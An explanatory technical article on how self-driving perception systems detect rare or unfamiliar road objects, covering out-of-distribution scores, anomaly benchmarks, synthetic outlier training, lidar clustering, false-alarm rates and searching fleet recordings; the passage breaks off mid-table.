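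Waymo could publish a separate rate for wheelchair users, but there would probably be too few crashes for it to mean much. Carriages illustrate the problem. If Waymo's cars met one every million miles, they would have met 200 in the 200 million miles they have driven. If they hit one in every 200 carriages on average, the chance of no carriage crashes so far would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. At three in every 200, an alarming rate, the chance would still be about 5%. A record with no carriage crashes would therefore be weak evidence of how well the cars detect carriages. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and the software is unchanged. Neither assumption holds, because the cars share software that Waymo regularly updates.

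The recalls have the opposite weakness, because they count failures but not the times the cars drove correctly. Eleven closed-lane incidents would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars had met 1,100 closed lanes, and 0.01% if they had met 110,000. Without the number of closed lanes the cars met, nobody can calculate the failure rate or compare it with the rate for human drivers.

Even with the total, eleven incidents would give only a rough estimate. If the incidents were independent, the expected number over a similar period could reasonably be anywhere from about 5 to 20. They probably weren't all independent, because three took place on one day. Two cars met the same pickup in Phoenix, and the seven Bay Area cars in May may have met the same roadworks. Several incidents can therefore come from one unusual situation and one software fault.

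Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the failure. A collision, or a robotaxi among construction workers, is hard to overlook. If a car fails to detect a wheelchair user on the pavement but drives past without touching her, there may be no complaint or crash report, even though the same error would be dangerous at a crossing. Companies could look for such cases by having people mark every wheelchair user and animal in a random sample of recordings, then checking how early the software detected each one. This would count encounters as well as failures, without waiting for a collision.

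## Detecting that an object is unfamiliar

A car's software can avoid a fallen wardrobe without identifying it as a wardrobe. It needs to detect that something solid is ahead and, ideally, that the object fits none of the listed classes, so that the planner can slow down or steer round it. Some methods check a detector's scores for signs that an object is unfamiliar, or give the detector an extra "unknown" class. Others ignore classes and look for anything that stands up from the road. All of them can raise false alarms, such as mistaking a shadow for an object, and braking unnecessarily is also dangerous.

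### Scores that reveal a doubtful label

The simplest check uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the network gives to any listed class. If it falls below a threshold, the software flags the object as unfamiliar. This takes almost no extra computation because the network has already calculated the probability. But, as shown earlier, an object that resembles nothing on the list can still get a high probability.

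The energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

*E* = −ln Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

Here *s*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*. If at least one score is high, the energy is low. If all the scores are low, the energy is high and the software flags the object.

Distance scores compare an object with the training examples of its supposed class. Nitsch and colleagues calculate the average raw scores for each class, written as a vector **μ**, and compare them with the new object's scores **x**:

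cosine score = (**x** · **μ**) / (|**x**| |**μ**|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the average car in the training data scores 9 for car, −2 for pedestrian and −3 for cyclist. The table compares this average car with the horse-drawn carriage from the earlier softmax example.

| Object | Raw scores | Maximum softmax | Energy | Cosine score |
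|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average car | 9, −2, −3 | over 0.99 | −9.0 | 1.00 |
| Carriage | 4, 1, 0.5 | 0.93 | −4.1 | 0.81 |
| Object with each score 7 lower | −3, −6, −6.5 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the softmax check accepts the last two objects as cars, while the cosine check flags both as unfamiliar. Their energy scores differ clearly. Every threshold causes some errors, though, because a real car half hidden behind a van may also produce unusual scores.

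Nitsch and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much a class normally varies:

*d* = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

The matrix **Σ** records how widely the scores of the training examples spread and how they vary together. A gap of 4 from the average score for cars is unremarkable if cars' scores typically differ from that average by 2, but it is a strong sign of an unfamiliar object if they typically differ by 0.5.

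The researchers compared the scores on a mix of street objects from nuScenes and pictures from ImageNet, a general photograph collection. They measured average precision for picking out the street objects, where 100 is perfect. Maximum softmax reached 64.5, the Mahalanobis distance 65.9 and the cosine score 88.8. Training with artificial outliers raised softmax to 75.0 and cosine to 91.5. After this training, softmax was slightly better than cosine at picking out the ImageNet pictures, with 90.6 against 87.9. ImageNet contains some cars, and most of its pictures look much less like a listed road user than a carriage does.

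Huang and colleagues ran a harder test using only unlisted objects that their lidar detector had already misclassified. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar objects) correctly, the best method, normalizing flows, still got 27% of the other group wrong. Normalizing flows estimate how probable an object's internal features are in the training data. The error was 34% for maximum softmax, 51% for the Mahalanobis distance and 97% for one measure of the network's uncertainty.

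The results also varied with the kind of object. The error for maximum softmax was 10% on objects from the CARLA simulator but 52% on unusual vehicles, such as diggers, from Waymo's data. Huang and colleagues suggest combining several scores, since no single score worked consistently on every kind of object.

A more serious limitation is that the software can calculate these scores only for boxes the detector has drawn. If the detector treats a sheep as background, it draws no box, so the software has nothing to score. A better score can therefore correct some wrong names but can't recover a missed object.

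### ORE's "unknown" class

ORE, the open-world detector from Joseph and colleagues, tries to recover missed objects by learning from its own proposals. It adds three steps to Faster R-CNN:

1. During training, it takes the proposals with the highest objectness scores that match no annotated box and labels them "unknown".
2. It keeps an average feature vector for each class, including "unknown". Training pulls each object's features towards the average for its own class and pushes them a minimum distance away from the others.
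3. After training, it calculates the energy of known and unknown objects in a separate labelled set and fits a probability curve to each group. A new object counts as unknown if its energy fits the unknown group's curve better.

ORE's weak point is the first step. The proposal network learns what an object looks like from the listed classes, so it may give a high score to a patch of wall with sharp edges and a low one to a sheep, in which case ORE learns "unknown" partly from walls. The third step also needs labelled examples of unknown objects, which a developer doesn't have for objects nobody anticipated. *CODA* argues that a system that could learn this separation from unlabelled images would be more useful, because labelling is so expensive. ORE's average recall of 3.4 on *CODA*'s novel classes suggests that its own proposals are a poor source of labels.

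### What the road benchmarks count as an anomaly

Three collections of images have shaped research on unfamiliar road objects, and they don't all test for the same thing.

In Lost and Found (2016), the anomalies are small obstacles that researchers placed on German roads and recorded with much the same camera setup as Cityscapes. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* that placing objects by hand limits their variety.

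Fishyscapes (2019) treats objects outside the Cityscapes classes as anomalies. One part reuses 375 scenes from Lost and Found. Another part, Static, consists of 1,030 Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from a general photograph collection. Pasted objects often have the wrong size or lighting, so a network might score well by detecting signs of pasting rather than unfamiliarity.

SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has two tests. RoadAnomaly uses photographs from the web and counts anything outside the Cityscapes classes as an anomaly, wherever it appears. RoadObstacle is closer to the driving problem because it covers only objects on the road ahead. Defining anomalies by the Cityscapes classes has odd effects. For example, a traffic cone is an anomaly in RoadAnomaly but an ordinary class in nuScenes.

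Researchers originally used these collections to score individual pixels. OoDIS, a 2025 benchmark, uses their images to score whole objects instead. The table shows the highest pixel scores that de Jorge and colleagues reported in 2024 for three methods, followed by box scores from a March 2026 comparison by Ilyas and colleagues. All the scores are forms of average precision.

| Test | Best pixel score, 2024 | Best earlier box score | Best box score, March 2026 |
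|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 98 | 48.5 | 57.6 |
| RoadAnomaly | about 95 | 22.7 | 29.4 |
| Fishyscapes, scenes from Lost and Found | 79 | 22.7 | 39.2 |

Two of the tests look nearly solved when judged by pixel scores, but not when judged by box scores. A network can get most of the pixels right by marking a flock of sheep as one large anomalous area, while the box test requires a separate, well-fitting box for each sheep. The pixel result may be enough for a car to stop for the flock, but tracking the sheep and predicting their movements requires detecting each animal separately.

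### Training on synthetic outliers

The best box scores in the table come from outlier exposure, which means adding unusual objects to the training data. Ilyas and colleagues gave these objects their own class, in four steps:

1. ChatGPT produced a list of objects that would be unusual in a street. The final list has 90 entries, including cardboard, tyres, sofas, dogs and walruses.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, painted them into nuImages street scenes, either over a listed object such as a car or onto empty road.
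3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, checked each painted area and tightened the box. If the generator had merely painted another car, the researchers restored the original picture. If it had painted nothing recognisable, they dropped the box.
4. The researchers took detectors already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on the new images, with seven ordinary classes and one class for everything painted in.

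The resulting 10,702 images contain 82,197 boxes around ordinary objects and 15,604 around outliers. The researchers compared this training with two alternatives that used the same street images. One was ordinary training without outliers. The other, VOS, creates outliers as artificial feature vectors instead of pictures and uses them to judge boxes the detector has already drawn.

| Training | RoadObstacle: found of 557 | False boxes | RoadAnomaly: found of 731 | False boxes | Lost and Found: found of 1,928 | False boxes |
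|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes only | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 | 553 | 3,932 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 | 334 | 921 |
| Painted outliers | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

With the new detector, recall on RoadObstacle rose from 25% to 85%. This is strong evidence that a detector can learn to box obstacles it would otherwise treat as background. VOS did very badly there because it doesn't teach the detector to propose new objects. But half of the new detector's boxes on RoadObstacle were false, as were two-thirds on Lost and Found. On RoadAnomaly, it found slightly fewer objects than ordinary training but produced less than a fifth as many false boxes.

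Small objects remain difficult. In the OoDIS results, the best average precision (AP) on RoadAnomaly was 64.2 for large objects and 7.4 for small ones.

Two further experiments show how much the labels matter. AP on RoadObstacle was 1.3 with the original loose boxes around the painted objects and 46.9 with the tightened boxes. When the researchers left 2,741 painted objects without boxes, so that training treated them as background, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0 to 20.0 for one detector and from 29.3 to 20.1 for another.

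Adding the outlier class slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary road users. AP over the seven classes fell from 42.2 to 40.6, with cars losing 1.2 points and bicycles 3.5. Painting over bicycles had removed more than a third of their boxes, which probably explains much of the bicycle loss. Pedestrians and buses, which the researchers never painted over, lost less than a point. Developers could easily avoid painting over bicycles too, and they could use fewer outliers, since a quarter of them already gave most of the benefit.

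### Whether the outliers are a new class list

The 90 names look very much like a class list. If the detector had learned to find only those 90 things, it would still fail on objects outside the list, just as detectors with shorter lists do.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the detectors need to have seen the same kinds of object in training as in the test. They removed the 20 object names that also occur in the benchmarks from the training list and trained the detectors again. One detector lost at most 1.5 points of average precision (AP) on any benchmark, and less than a point when 20 unrelated names, such as printers and lamps, were removed instead. A second detector lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found without the shared names and 4.1 without the unrelated ones. The detectors don't seem to depend much on having seen the exact kinds of object in the test. The second detector's losses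 suggest that the variety of the list matters more.

However, the removed objects were not entirely new to the detectors. The first detector was initially trained on COCO, whose labelled classes include dogs, sheep and horses. The list also contains many near relatives, so a detector never trained on a painted dog may still have been trained on a painted wolf or fox. A stricter test would remove every animal from both stages of training and check whether the detector could find a sheep.

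The choice of outliers can affect how well a method detects unfamiliar objects. De Jorge and colleagues painted two sets of outliers into the same street scenes with the same generator, so that only the names differed. One set used the names of COCO classes, and the other used 25 plausible street anomalies, such as wild animals and rubbish bags. A segmentation method called RPL reached a pixel AP of 68.0 on RoadAnomaly with the COCO names and 78.2 with the street anomalies. On the Lost and Found scenes, RPL also did better with the street anomalies, but two other methods did better with the COCO names.

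A detector trained on outliers can also find some objects that resemble them, so the outliers can serve as a sample of unfamiliar objects rather than a complete list. But the sample has gaps, as its 90 names include a manatee and a platypus and omit wheelchairs, pushchairs and horse-drawn carriages. Wang and colleagues' experiments with everyday photographs suggest that these gaps could matter, because recall for vehicles fell sharply when the training data contained no vehicles.

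Labels can also be inconsistent when the background contains real objects of the same kind as the painted outliers. Ilyas and colleagues left traffic cones out of their seven ordinary classes, but "pylon" is one of the names for painted objects. Real cones in the nuImages scenes therefore appear to count as background, while painted ones count as anomalies. The same would apply to any real wheelchair or animal in those scenes. Using the boxes that nuImages already has for such objects would be an easy improvement.

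### Finding obstacles by shape

Lidar can detect an object on the road even if no annotator has ever labelled one like it. The software removes the ground points from the lidar scan, groups the rest into clusters and treats any cluster in the car's path as an obstacle.

*CODA*'s search tool, COPG, finds the ground with a method called RANSAC. This fits a plane through a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points lie close to it, and repeats. The plane with the most points close to it is normally the road. COPG deletes those points, then decides which neighbouring points belong together. Suppose two neighbouring laser beams, separated by an angle α, hit points at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, where *d*₁ is the longer. The line between the points meets the longer beam at an angle

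θ = arctan(*d*₂ sin α / (*d*₁ − *d*₂ cos α))

A large angle suggests one continuous surface, and a small one suggests a gap between two objects. If α is 0.2° and the distances are 20.1 and 20 metres, θ is about 35°. If the distances are 25 and 20 metres, θ is less than 1°. With a threshold of 10°, the software would join the first pair and separate the second.

COPG then draws a box around each cluster in the camera image and applies the background and common-class filters described earlier. The *CODA* team tested COPG as a detector on 309 KITTI scenes that people had selected without its help. The figures are recall for medium and large objects; the scenes contain no small ones.

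| Method | Medium, IoU 0.5 | Large, IoU 0.5 | Medium, IoU 0.3 | Large, IoU 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 28.8 |
| COPG | 23.8 | 44.9 | 39.6 | 63.9 |

COPG found more than five times as many large objects as Faster R-CNN at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. The gap is much smaller at 0.3, because some of Faster R-CNN's boxes were too loose to count at 0.5. The table gives only recall, so it doesn't show how many false boxes either method drew. COPG was meant to find scenes for people to check, so a false box wasted a little of their time, whereas in a moving car it might cause sudden braking.

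Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022) give examples of such false boxes in *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*. Their software used a camera to find the road, clustered the lidar points above it and removed the clusters that a lidar detector recognised. It then used CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to compare the remaining clusters with the names of 16 common objects. They tested it on Waymo's recordings, which have no labels for unusual objects, so they could report only examples. The software correctly flagged a rubbish skip on the road, but it also wrongly flagged parts of an overhanging tree and a piece of pavement, and merged several cones and a fence into one object. In another scene it found a large box by its shape, but CLIP matched it to "truck", so the software no longer treated it as unknown.

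A more basic problem is that distant objects return fewer lidar points. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, and a box half a metre wide and high lies on the road. The box returns about 26 points at 20 metres but only 3 at 60 metres. Bogdoll and colleagues required at least 30 points for a cluster. Under that rule, the software would not detect the box until it was about 18 metres away, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs almost 21 metres to stop. With a lower minimum, the software would detect the box sooner but mistake more stray reflections for obstacles.

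Removing the road can also remove flat objects. COPG removes points near the ground to avoid reporting tin cans and small branches, but this can also remove the points from a plank with nails in it. An open manhole has no raised surface to cluster.

Other objects have a shape but would offer a car little resistance. A plastic bag blowing across the road and a rock of the same size may form similar clusters of lidar points, although a driver would brake hard only for the rock. Steam and smoke can also reflect laser pulses. In one of Bogdoll and colleagues' scenes, the lidar returned a cluster from smoke that did not show up in the camera image, and the camera check removed it. The same check wrongly removed the large box, which was a real obstacle.

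Occupancy prediction represents the shapes of things around the car by dividing the whole space into small cubes. A neural network estimates the probability that each cube contains something solid. Dividing a region 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high into 40-centimetre cubes produces 640,000 of them. Engineers can produce much of the training data by combining successive lidar scans, without people having to draw a box around each object or name it. After training, the network can also work from camera images alone.

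The planner can avoid the occupied cubes even if no detector has identified the object in them. The cubes can also show that a load sticks out beyond a lorry, which a single box might not. But a plank 5 centimetres high takes up only an eighth of the height of a 40-centimetre cube, and the network can still learn to miss shapes that rarely appear in its training data. OoDIS and *CODA* score boxes or image regions, so neither shows how occupancy networks compare with the other methods on unfamiliar objects.

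### How many false alarms a car can tolerate

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms because the software checks so many objects. If a detector reports 20 objects in each image and processes 10 images a second, the software makes 200 checks a second. If it wrongly flags 1% of familiar objects as unfamiliar, it produces two false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour.

Tracking an object across successive images can remove many of these false alarms. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row for one object would be one in a million, and the car would get fewer than one false alarm an hour. Waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

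However, errors in successive images are unlikely to be independent, because a strangely shaped bush looks much the same a tenth of a second later. False alarms should therefore be counted per object as well as per image. If each object stays in view for five seconds, the car passes 14,400 objects an hour. If the software persistently misjudges 1% of them, 144 false alarms an hour get through the tracking filter. If one in twenty of those objects is in the car's path, about seven false alarms an hour remain.

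Real unfamiliar obstacles may be much rarer than false alarms. If the car meets one in its path every ten hours, it will get about 72 false alarms for each real obstacle. Uber added its one-second delay because it feared that its cars would brake for false alarms.

An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. In Huang and colleagues' test, every method would wrongly flag at least 5% of familiar objects at the reported thresholds, whether the 95% refers to familiar or unfamiliar objects. Before tracking, a 5% error rate would produce 36,000 false flags an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the software would then miss more unfamiliar objects.

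The harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. Slowing slightly for a doubtful object at 60 metres is a minor nuisance, while full braking at 15 metres could cause a rear-end collision. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest using their flags to request help from a remote operator or to search recordings for new training examples. Many more false alarms are acceptable in the search, because a person checks them after the drive, when no passengers are at risk.

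### Harmful or harmless instead of a class

*Detecting What Matters* (2025) proposes dropping the question of familiarity altogether. Its detector assigns every object one of two labels, "harmful" or "harmless", according to whether the object lies in a danger zone ahead of the car. The zone is about as wide as a lane and turns with the steering. Its length in metres is

length = 2 × speed in metres per second + a minimum safe distance

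The researchers used CARLA to produce labelled training scenes, and gave a BEVFusion detector the car's speed and steering angle along with the camera and lidar data. They then added 11 kinds of object that were absent from the training scenes, including barrels, hay bales and cardboard boxes. For harmful objects, average precision fell from 0.79 on scenes with only familiar objects to 0.65 on the new objects. For harmless objects, it fell from 0.83 to 0.34. The figures for new objects include false detections on the background as errors. Excluding these detections raises average precision to 0.71 for harmful objects and 0.72 for harmless ones.

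The detector evidently learned to find objects it had not seen, at least in a simulator, but it's less clear that the new labels were responsible. The training scenes contain boxes around more than 120,000 static objects, many more than usual in a street dataset. The researchers didn't compare their detector with one trained on the same boxes with the single label "object", which might find barrels and hay bales equally well. Ordinary geometry could then determine whether each box lay in the danger zone, without the early "harmful" labels that the researchers observed.

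The formula also makes the zone too short at high speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With half a second to respond and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 79 metres to stop. At that speed the zone is 60 metres plus the minimum distance, so the minimum would have to be at least 19 metres. At 50 km/h the zone is comfortably long enough.

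More fundamentally, the labels ignore what the object is. The paper's motivating example is a car that mistakes a heavy piece of metal for rubbish, yet its rule gives metal and rubbish the same label if they lie in the same place. The rule labels a plastic bag in the lane "harmful" but a child standing at the kerb "harmless". The deer from the earlier example, four metres from the car's path, is also "harmless" until it starts to run. The researchers call the rule a first step and plan to develop better measures of harm. To label the deer correctly, such a measure would have to include how an animal might move, which the object's class was meant to indicate.

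## Adding rare examples and dropping the fixed class list

A planner can slow down for a deer before it runs only if the software has some information about deer. The most common proposal is to collect more data. A fleet records far more than its engineers can look at, and some of those recordings show deer, wheelchair users and horse-drawn carriages. Engineers find these images, annotators label them, and a detector trained on enough of them recognises new examples. Supporters argue that anything still missing from the training data will be so rare that the remaining risk is acceptable.

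The conclusion holds only if all of those steps work. Some researchers try to avoid part of the work by using detectors that take their class names from text, or planners that don't name objects.

### Searching recordings by text or by example

A fleet records too many images for people to look through, so the first step relies on search software. An image encoder, a neural network trained on captioned pictures, turns each stored image into a vector. A text encoder turns a phrase such as "a donkey on the road" into a vector of the same length. Training gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors, so the software can rank the images by the cosine between their vectors and the phrase's. The search can also start from an example picture.

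Embacher and colleagues tested eight models in this way on SearchAD's private test images. For each of the 90 rare classes, they wrote up to three keywords and four descriptions and chose five example pictures. They scored each ranking by average precision. In a search, this is the precision at the rank of each correct image, averaged over the correct images. If a collection has three donkey images and the search ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.60.

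The best model, NARADIO, averaged 14.3% over the 90 classes with text queries and 8.3% with example pictures. It had not been trained on SearchAD, so this was a zero-shot test. The other seven models scored between 5.3% and 9.6% with text. Training one of them, BLIP2, on SearchAD's labelled images raised its score from 9.1% to 12.1% with text and from 8.0% to 11.1% with example pictures. The researchers did not adjust the training settings or use the boxes, so a more careful attempt would probably gain more.

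The averages hide large differences between classes. The table gives the best score that any of the eight models reached.

| Class | Text query | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 60.7% | 52.0% |
| Horse-drawn carriage | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| Pushchair | 30.6% | 12.1% |
| Dog | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Person with sticks or crutches | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| Rollator | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Wheelchair | 5.7% | 8.7% |
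| Donkey | 0.2% | 0.1% |

No single model reached all of these scores. The results for the rarest classes are also unstable, because they depend on very few images. On the validation images, three models ranked a picture of firefighters first and scored 100% for that class, while another scored 3.3%.

Many of the errors are understandable. Searches for cows returned more animal warning signs than searches for the signs themselves, and searches for medical staff returned ambulances. A person can reject such images quickly.

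Small objects are a harder problem. BLIP2 scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third. It shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a donkey 40 pixels wide in a street image 1,600 pixels wide ends up less than 6 pixels wide. NARADIO accepts images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and keeps 4,096 vectors for each one, so one vector can largely represent a single small object, but the vectors for each image take up more than 9 megabytes at two bytes per number. The close focus on patches also makes NARADIO less accurate on whole scenes. It scored 1.6% on fog, where BLIP2 scored 87.3%, and one of its typical errors was to mistake a dirty windscreen for fog.

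Embacher and colleagues also tried cutting each image into regions and encoding them separately, which raised BLIP2's score with example pictures from 8.0% to 12.5%. They took the regions from the first stage of Faster R-CNN because the full detector would have discarded objects outside its class list as background.

### A thousand images of donkeys

Mostipak found donkeys in 9 of SearchAD's 344,966 images. At that rate, a developer who wants 1,000 images of donkeys needs about 38 million images. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 20 to 84 million, since a count as low as nine varies a lot by chance.

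A large fleet could easily record 38 million images. If all 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls were driving and each saved one image a second, they would take less than two and a half hours. But SearchAD's images come from many countries, and donkeys are rarer in central San Francisco, so robotaxis there would need to record more images to find as many. A donkey that stayed in view for ten seconds would also appear in ten images, so 1,000 images of donkeys might show only 100 animals.

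Looking through the images takes much longer. At a minute per image, roughly the speed of SearchAD's annotators, 38 million images would take about 640,000 hours. Even a poor search would shorten this. If the software's precision for donkeys stayed at 0.22%, the best score in the test, one in 455 returned images would show a donkey, and a reviewer would have to look at 455,000 images to find 1,000 with donkeys. At two seconds each, that would take about 250 hours. In practice, precision would fall further down the ranking, so the last few hundred donkeys would take longer to find than the first.

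Mostipak, whose employer sells software for this kind of search, argues that retrieval doesn't have to be perfect to be better than scrolling through images by hand. The donkey calculation supports this, at least for classes someone thinks to look for.

At this scale, search time depends heavily on the method. BLIP2 encodes each image only once, and a query over SearchAD's 78,832 test images then took 5.6 seconds, or 0.3 seconds with an index. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO combines the query with the image inside the network, so it has to process every image again for each new query, which took 21 to 23 hours. If search time grows in proportion to the number of images, a query over 38 million images would take BLIP2 about 45 minutes without an index, and Grounding DINO more than 14 months on the same hardware.

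Text search still requires someone to think of the right words. Mostipak gives the examples of a person wearing a bin bag in the rain and a wheelchair that has tipped over. Searching by example requires a first picture instead of words. The lidar search in *CODA* requires neither, but it can't tell donkeys from bins.

### Labelling what the search finds

The second step, drawing boxes, takes about 17 hours for 1,000 images at a minute per image. The difficulty is in the older training images, where any donkey that annotators left unboxed still counts as background. Donkeys are rare enough that there may be only a handful to correct, but there could be thousands of unboxed pushchairs or bins.

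Such omissions lowered accuracy in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with painted objects. Developers can reduce the harm by searching the old images for examples of each new class, or by leaving doubtful regions out of the training loss.

Some of the labels already exist, such as the boxes for wheelchairs, pushchairs and animals that the nuScenes benchmark excludes. Anyone who trains a detector on nuScenes could include them in training with almost no extra work.

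### Learning from one example or from artificial ones

The number of examples a model needs depends on how much the members of a class differ. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) starts with an ordinary image classifier whose training set contains one sample of each rare sign. In this kind of active learning, the classifier ranks unlabelled images by how likely they are to show the rare class, then people label the top-ranked images and retrain the classifier with the new examples. This can work even if the classifier initially gives the rare class very low probabilities, as long as it ranks images of that class above the others.

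Traffic signs are easier to learn from a few examples than wheelchair users are. Each type of sign has a standard design, so one example shows nearly everything except how the lighting and angle will vary. A picture of one wheelchair user doesn't show what the next wheelchair will look like, or that its user may travel backwards.

*Search and Detect* (Sidhu, 2025) describes a method that needs no further training. The software collects web pictures of the target object and of other things, then combines their vectors into a query for the new image. On LVIS, a general benchmark with many rare classes, this improved mean average precision by almost 60% over Grounding DINO. Sidhu also reports that the results stayed stable when the example pictures changed. The choice of pictures mattered more in SearchAD's tests, where replacing the five chosen examples with random ones lowered BLIP2's score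 from 8.0% to 5.4%. Web pictures also tend to show an object large and in the centre, so the gain on LVIS may not carry over to small objects, such as a donkey 40 pixels wide.

Artificial examples avoid the search. The best evidence that they help on real images comes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose painted objects greatly improved recall on real road obstacles, but the detector also drew many false boxes. It only had to put all these objects into one class. Teaching it to tell a deer from a dog would also require pictures that show each animal accurately.

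A model can also learn a class from real examples in a narrow source and recognise it elsewhere. SearchAD's training images of caravans come mostly from one dataset, yet after training, BLIP2's 25 best matches for caravans came from 6 of the 11 datasets. But caravans are large and look much alike, so this is weak evidence that the same would hold for wheelchairs or donkeys.

A developer also has to measure rare classes separately to know whether the extra examples helped. Mostipak compared two detectors on a demonstration dataset. Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than RetinaNet (0.396 against 0.381) but did worse on many of the rare classes.

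### Detectors that take their class names from text

A closed-set detector stores one learned vector **w**ₖ for each class and scores an image region, whose features form the vector **r**, by multiplying the two:

*s*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **r**

To add a class, engineers need labelled examples from which training can work out a new **w**ₖ. An open-vocabulary detector replaces **w**ₖ with a vector **t**ₖ that a text encoder produces from the name of the class:

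*s*ₖ = (**t**ₖ · **r**) / (|**t**ₖ| |**r**|)

A user can then add "horse-drawn carriage" by typing it. This works if the detector learned from enough captioned pictures to match the words to the right image features.

The list of names still matters when the detector is in use. Suppose an image region showing a carriage scores 0.31 for "horse-drawn carriage" and 0.24 for "car", and the detector reports anything above 0.23. With both names in the prompt, "horse-drawn carriage" is the better match. If the prompt omits that name, the detector reports a car, as a closed-set detector might.

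The wording of the prompt also matters. When Embacher and colleagues gave Grounding DINO the single word "Rollator", it labelled a car as the rollator with a score of 0.43 and scored the actual rollator below 0.23. When they used a long description, the detector matched the words "the image" to the Mercedes star on the bonnet. The sentence "A person walking with their rollator" worked best. A developer can find out which wording works by testing on images that contain rollators, but can't do this for an object that nobody has thought to test.

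Speed is another constraint. The search times for SearchAD imply that Grounding DINO needed about a second per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. YOLO-World is faster and had slightly better average precision in the *OpenAD* tests (10.2 against 8.5), but Grounding DINO found more of the objects, with an average recall of 26.7 against 23.5.

### Combining a general detector with a specialised one

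*OpenAD* combines a general detector, which has no fixed class list, with a specialised one. It puts their confidence scores on the same scale, pools their boxes, and removes duplicates. Two boxes count as duplicates if they overlap enough and their names are similar enough in meaning.

The last two columns of the table give recall for scenes from datasets other than nuScenes, on which the specialised detectors were trained.

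| Detector | Type of box | AP | AR | AR, listed objects | AR, unlisted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World (general) | image | 10.2 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| Co-DETR (specialised) | image | 16.2 | 27.8 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Both combined | image | 16.9 | 34.4 | 30.4 | 7.2 |
| GenerateU with lidar (general) | 3D | 15.1 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
| BEVFusion (specialised) | 3D | 15.6 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
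| Both combined | 3D | 16.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 16.9 |

The largest gain is for listed objects in unfamiliar places. Combining the two detectors raised 3D recall to 39.1, well above either alone, so they must often have found different objects. A company moving into a new city might therefore benefit from a general detector even if it cares only about cars and pedestrians.

Combining the two detectors finds no more unlisted objects than the general detector finds alone. Recall fell very slightly, perhaps because only the 300 most confident boxes count and the specialised detector's boxes displaced some of the general detector's. Average precision rose by less than a point, so the combination doesn't remove many of the general detector's false boxes either.

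The rule for duplicates can also leave the planner with two conflicting labels for one object. If the specialised detector labels a carriage "car" and the general one labels it "horse-drawn carriage", the boxes overlap but the names may differ too much to merge, so both detections are kept. The planner must then predict how the object will move, and a cautious design would allow for both possibilities.

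### Planners that don't name objects

An end-to-end model outputs a path, so it can learn from a recording of a carriage even if nobody has drawn a box around it. If the human driver slowed down behind the carriage, the recorded path shows the right response.

The recordings still have to include carriages and show the driver reacting to them. One of SearchAD's donkey images, which Mostipak reproduces, shows two donkeys grazing at the edge of a road. Most drivers would pass them without braking, and a model trained to imitate such a drive would get no example of what to do when a donkey stands in the lane.

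Rare cases also barely affect the average error that training reduces. Suppose one training image in 38,000 shows a donkey in the car's path. If a model ignores the donkey and plans a route two metres off in that image, but makes no error in the others, its average error is 0.05 millimetres. Engineers can correct for this by showing the model rare cases more often, but they have to find those cases first.

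Waymo deliberately included rare scenarios in its published dataset for end-to-end driving, which suggests that its researchers don't expect ordinary recordings to be enough. Embacher and colleagues point out that the labels describe whole scenarios and that the dataset relies on filtering beforehand. The dataset can therefore lack whatever the filter missed, as CODA does.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *ExceptionDrive* by editing hazards into real camera images and comparing what planners did with and without them. They defined 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction or a road surface that has collapsed. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, checked 850 nuScenes scenes against each kind and found 3,446 suitable combinations of scene and hazard. An image editor added each hazard, leaving the rest of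 the scene largely unchanged. After an automatic quality check, 3,181 pairs of images remained. People inspected 168 pairs and accepted 163.

Each planner received the same navigation command and the same history for both versions of a scene, so a change in its path should come from the edit. The unsafe rate is the share of edited scenes in which the car's outline, moved along the planned path, overlaps the hazard. The clearance score also penalises paths that pass too close:

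clearance score = average of (1 − *u*) × min(*d* / *d*ₛ, 1)

Here *u* is 1 if the car enters the hazard region and 0 if it doesn't, *d* is the car's smallest distance from the region, and *d*ₛ is the required distance. If the car should keep one metre away and passes at 60 centimetres, the scene counts as 0.6. The last column of the table is the average distance between the planned positions with and without the hazard, presumably in metres.

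| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance score | Shift in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 |
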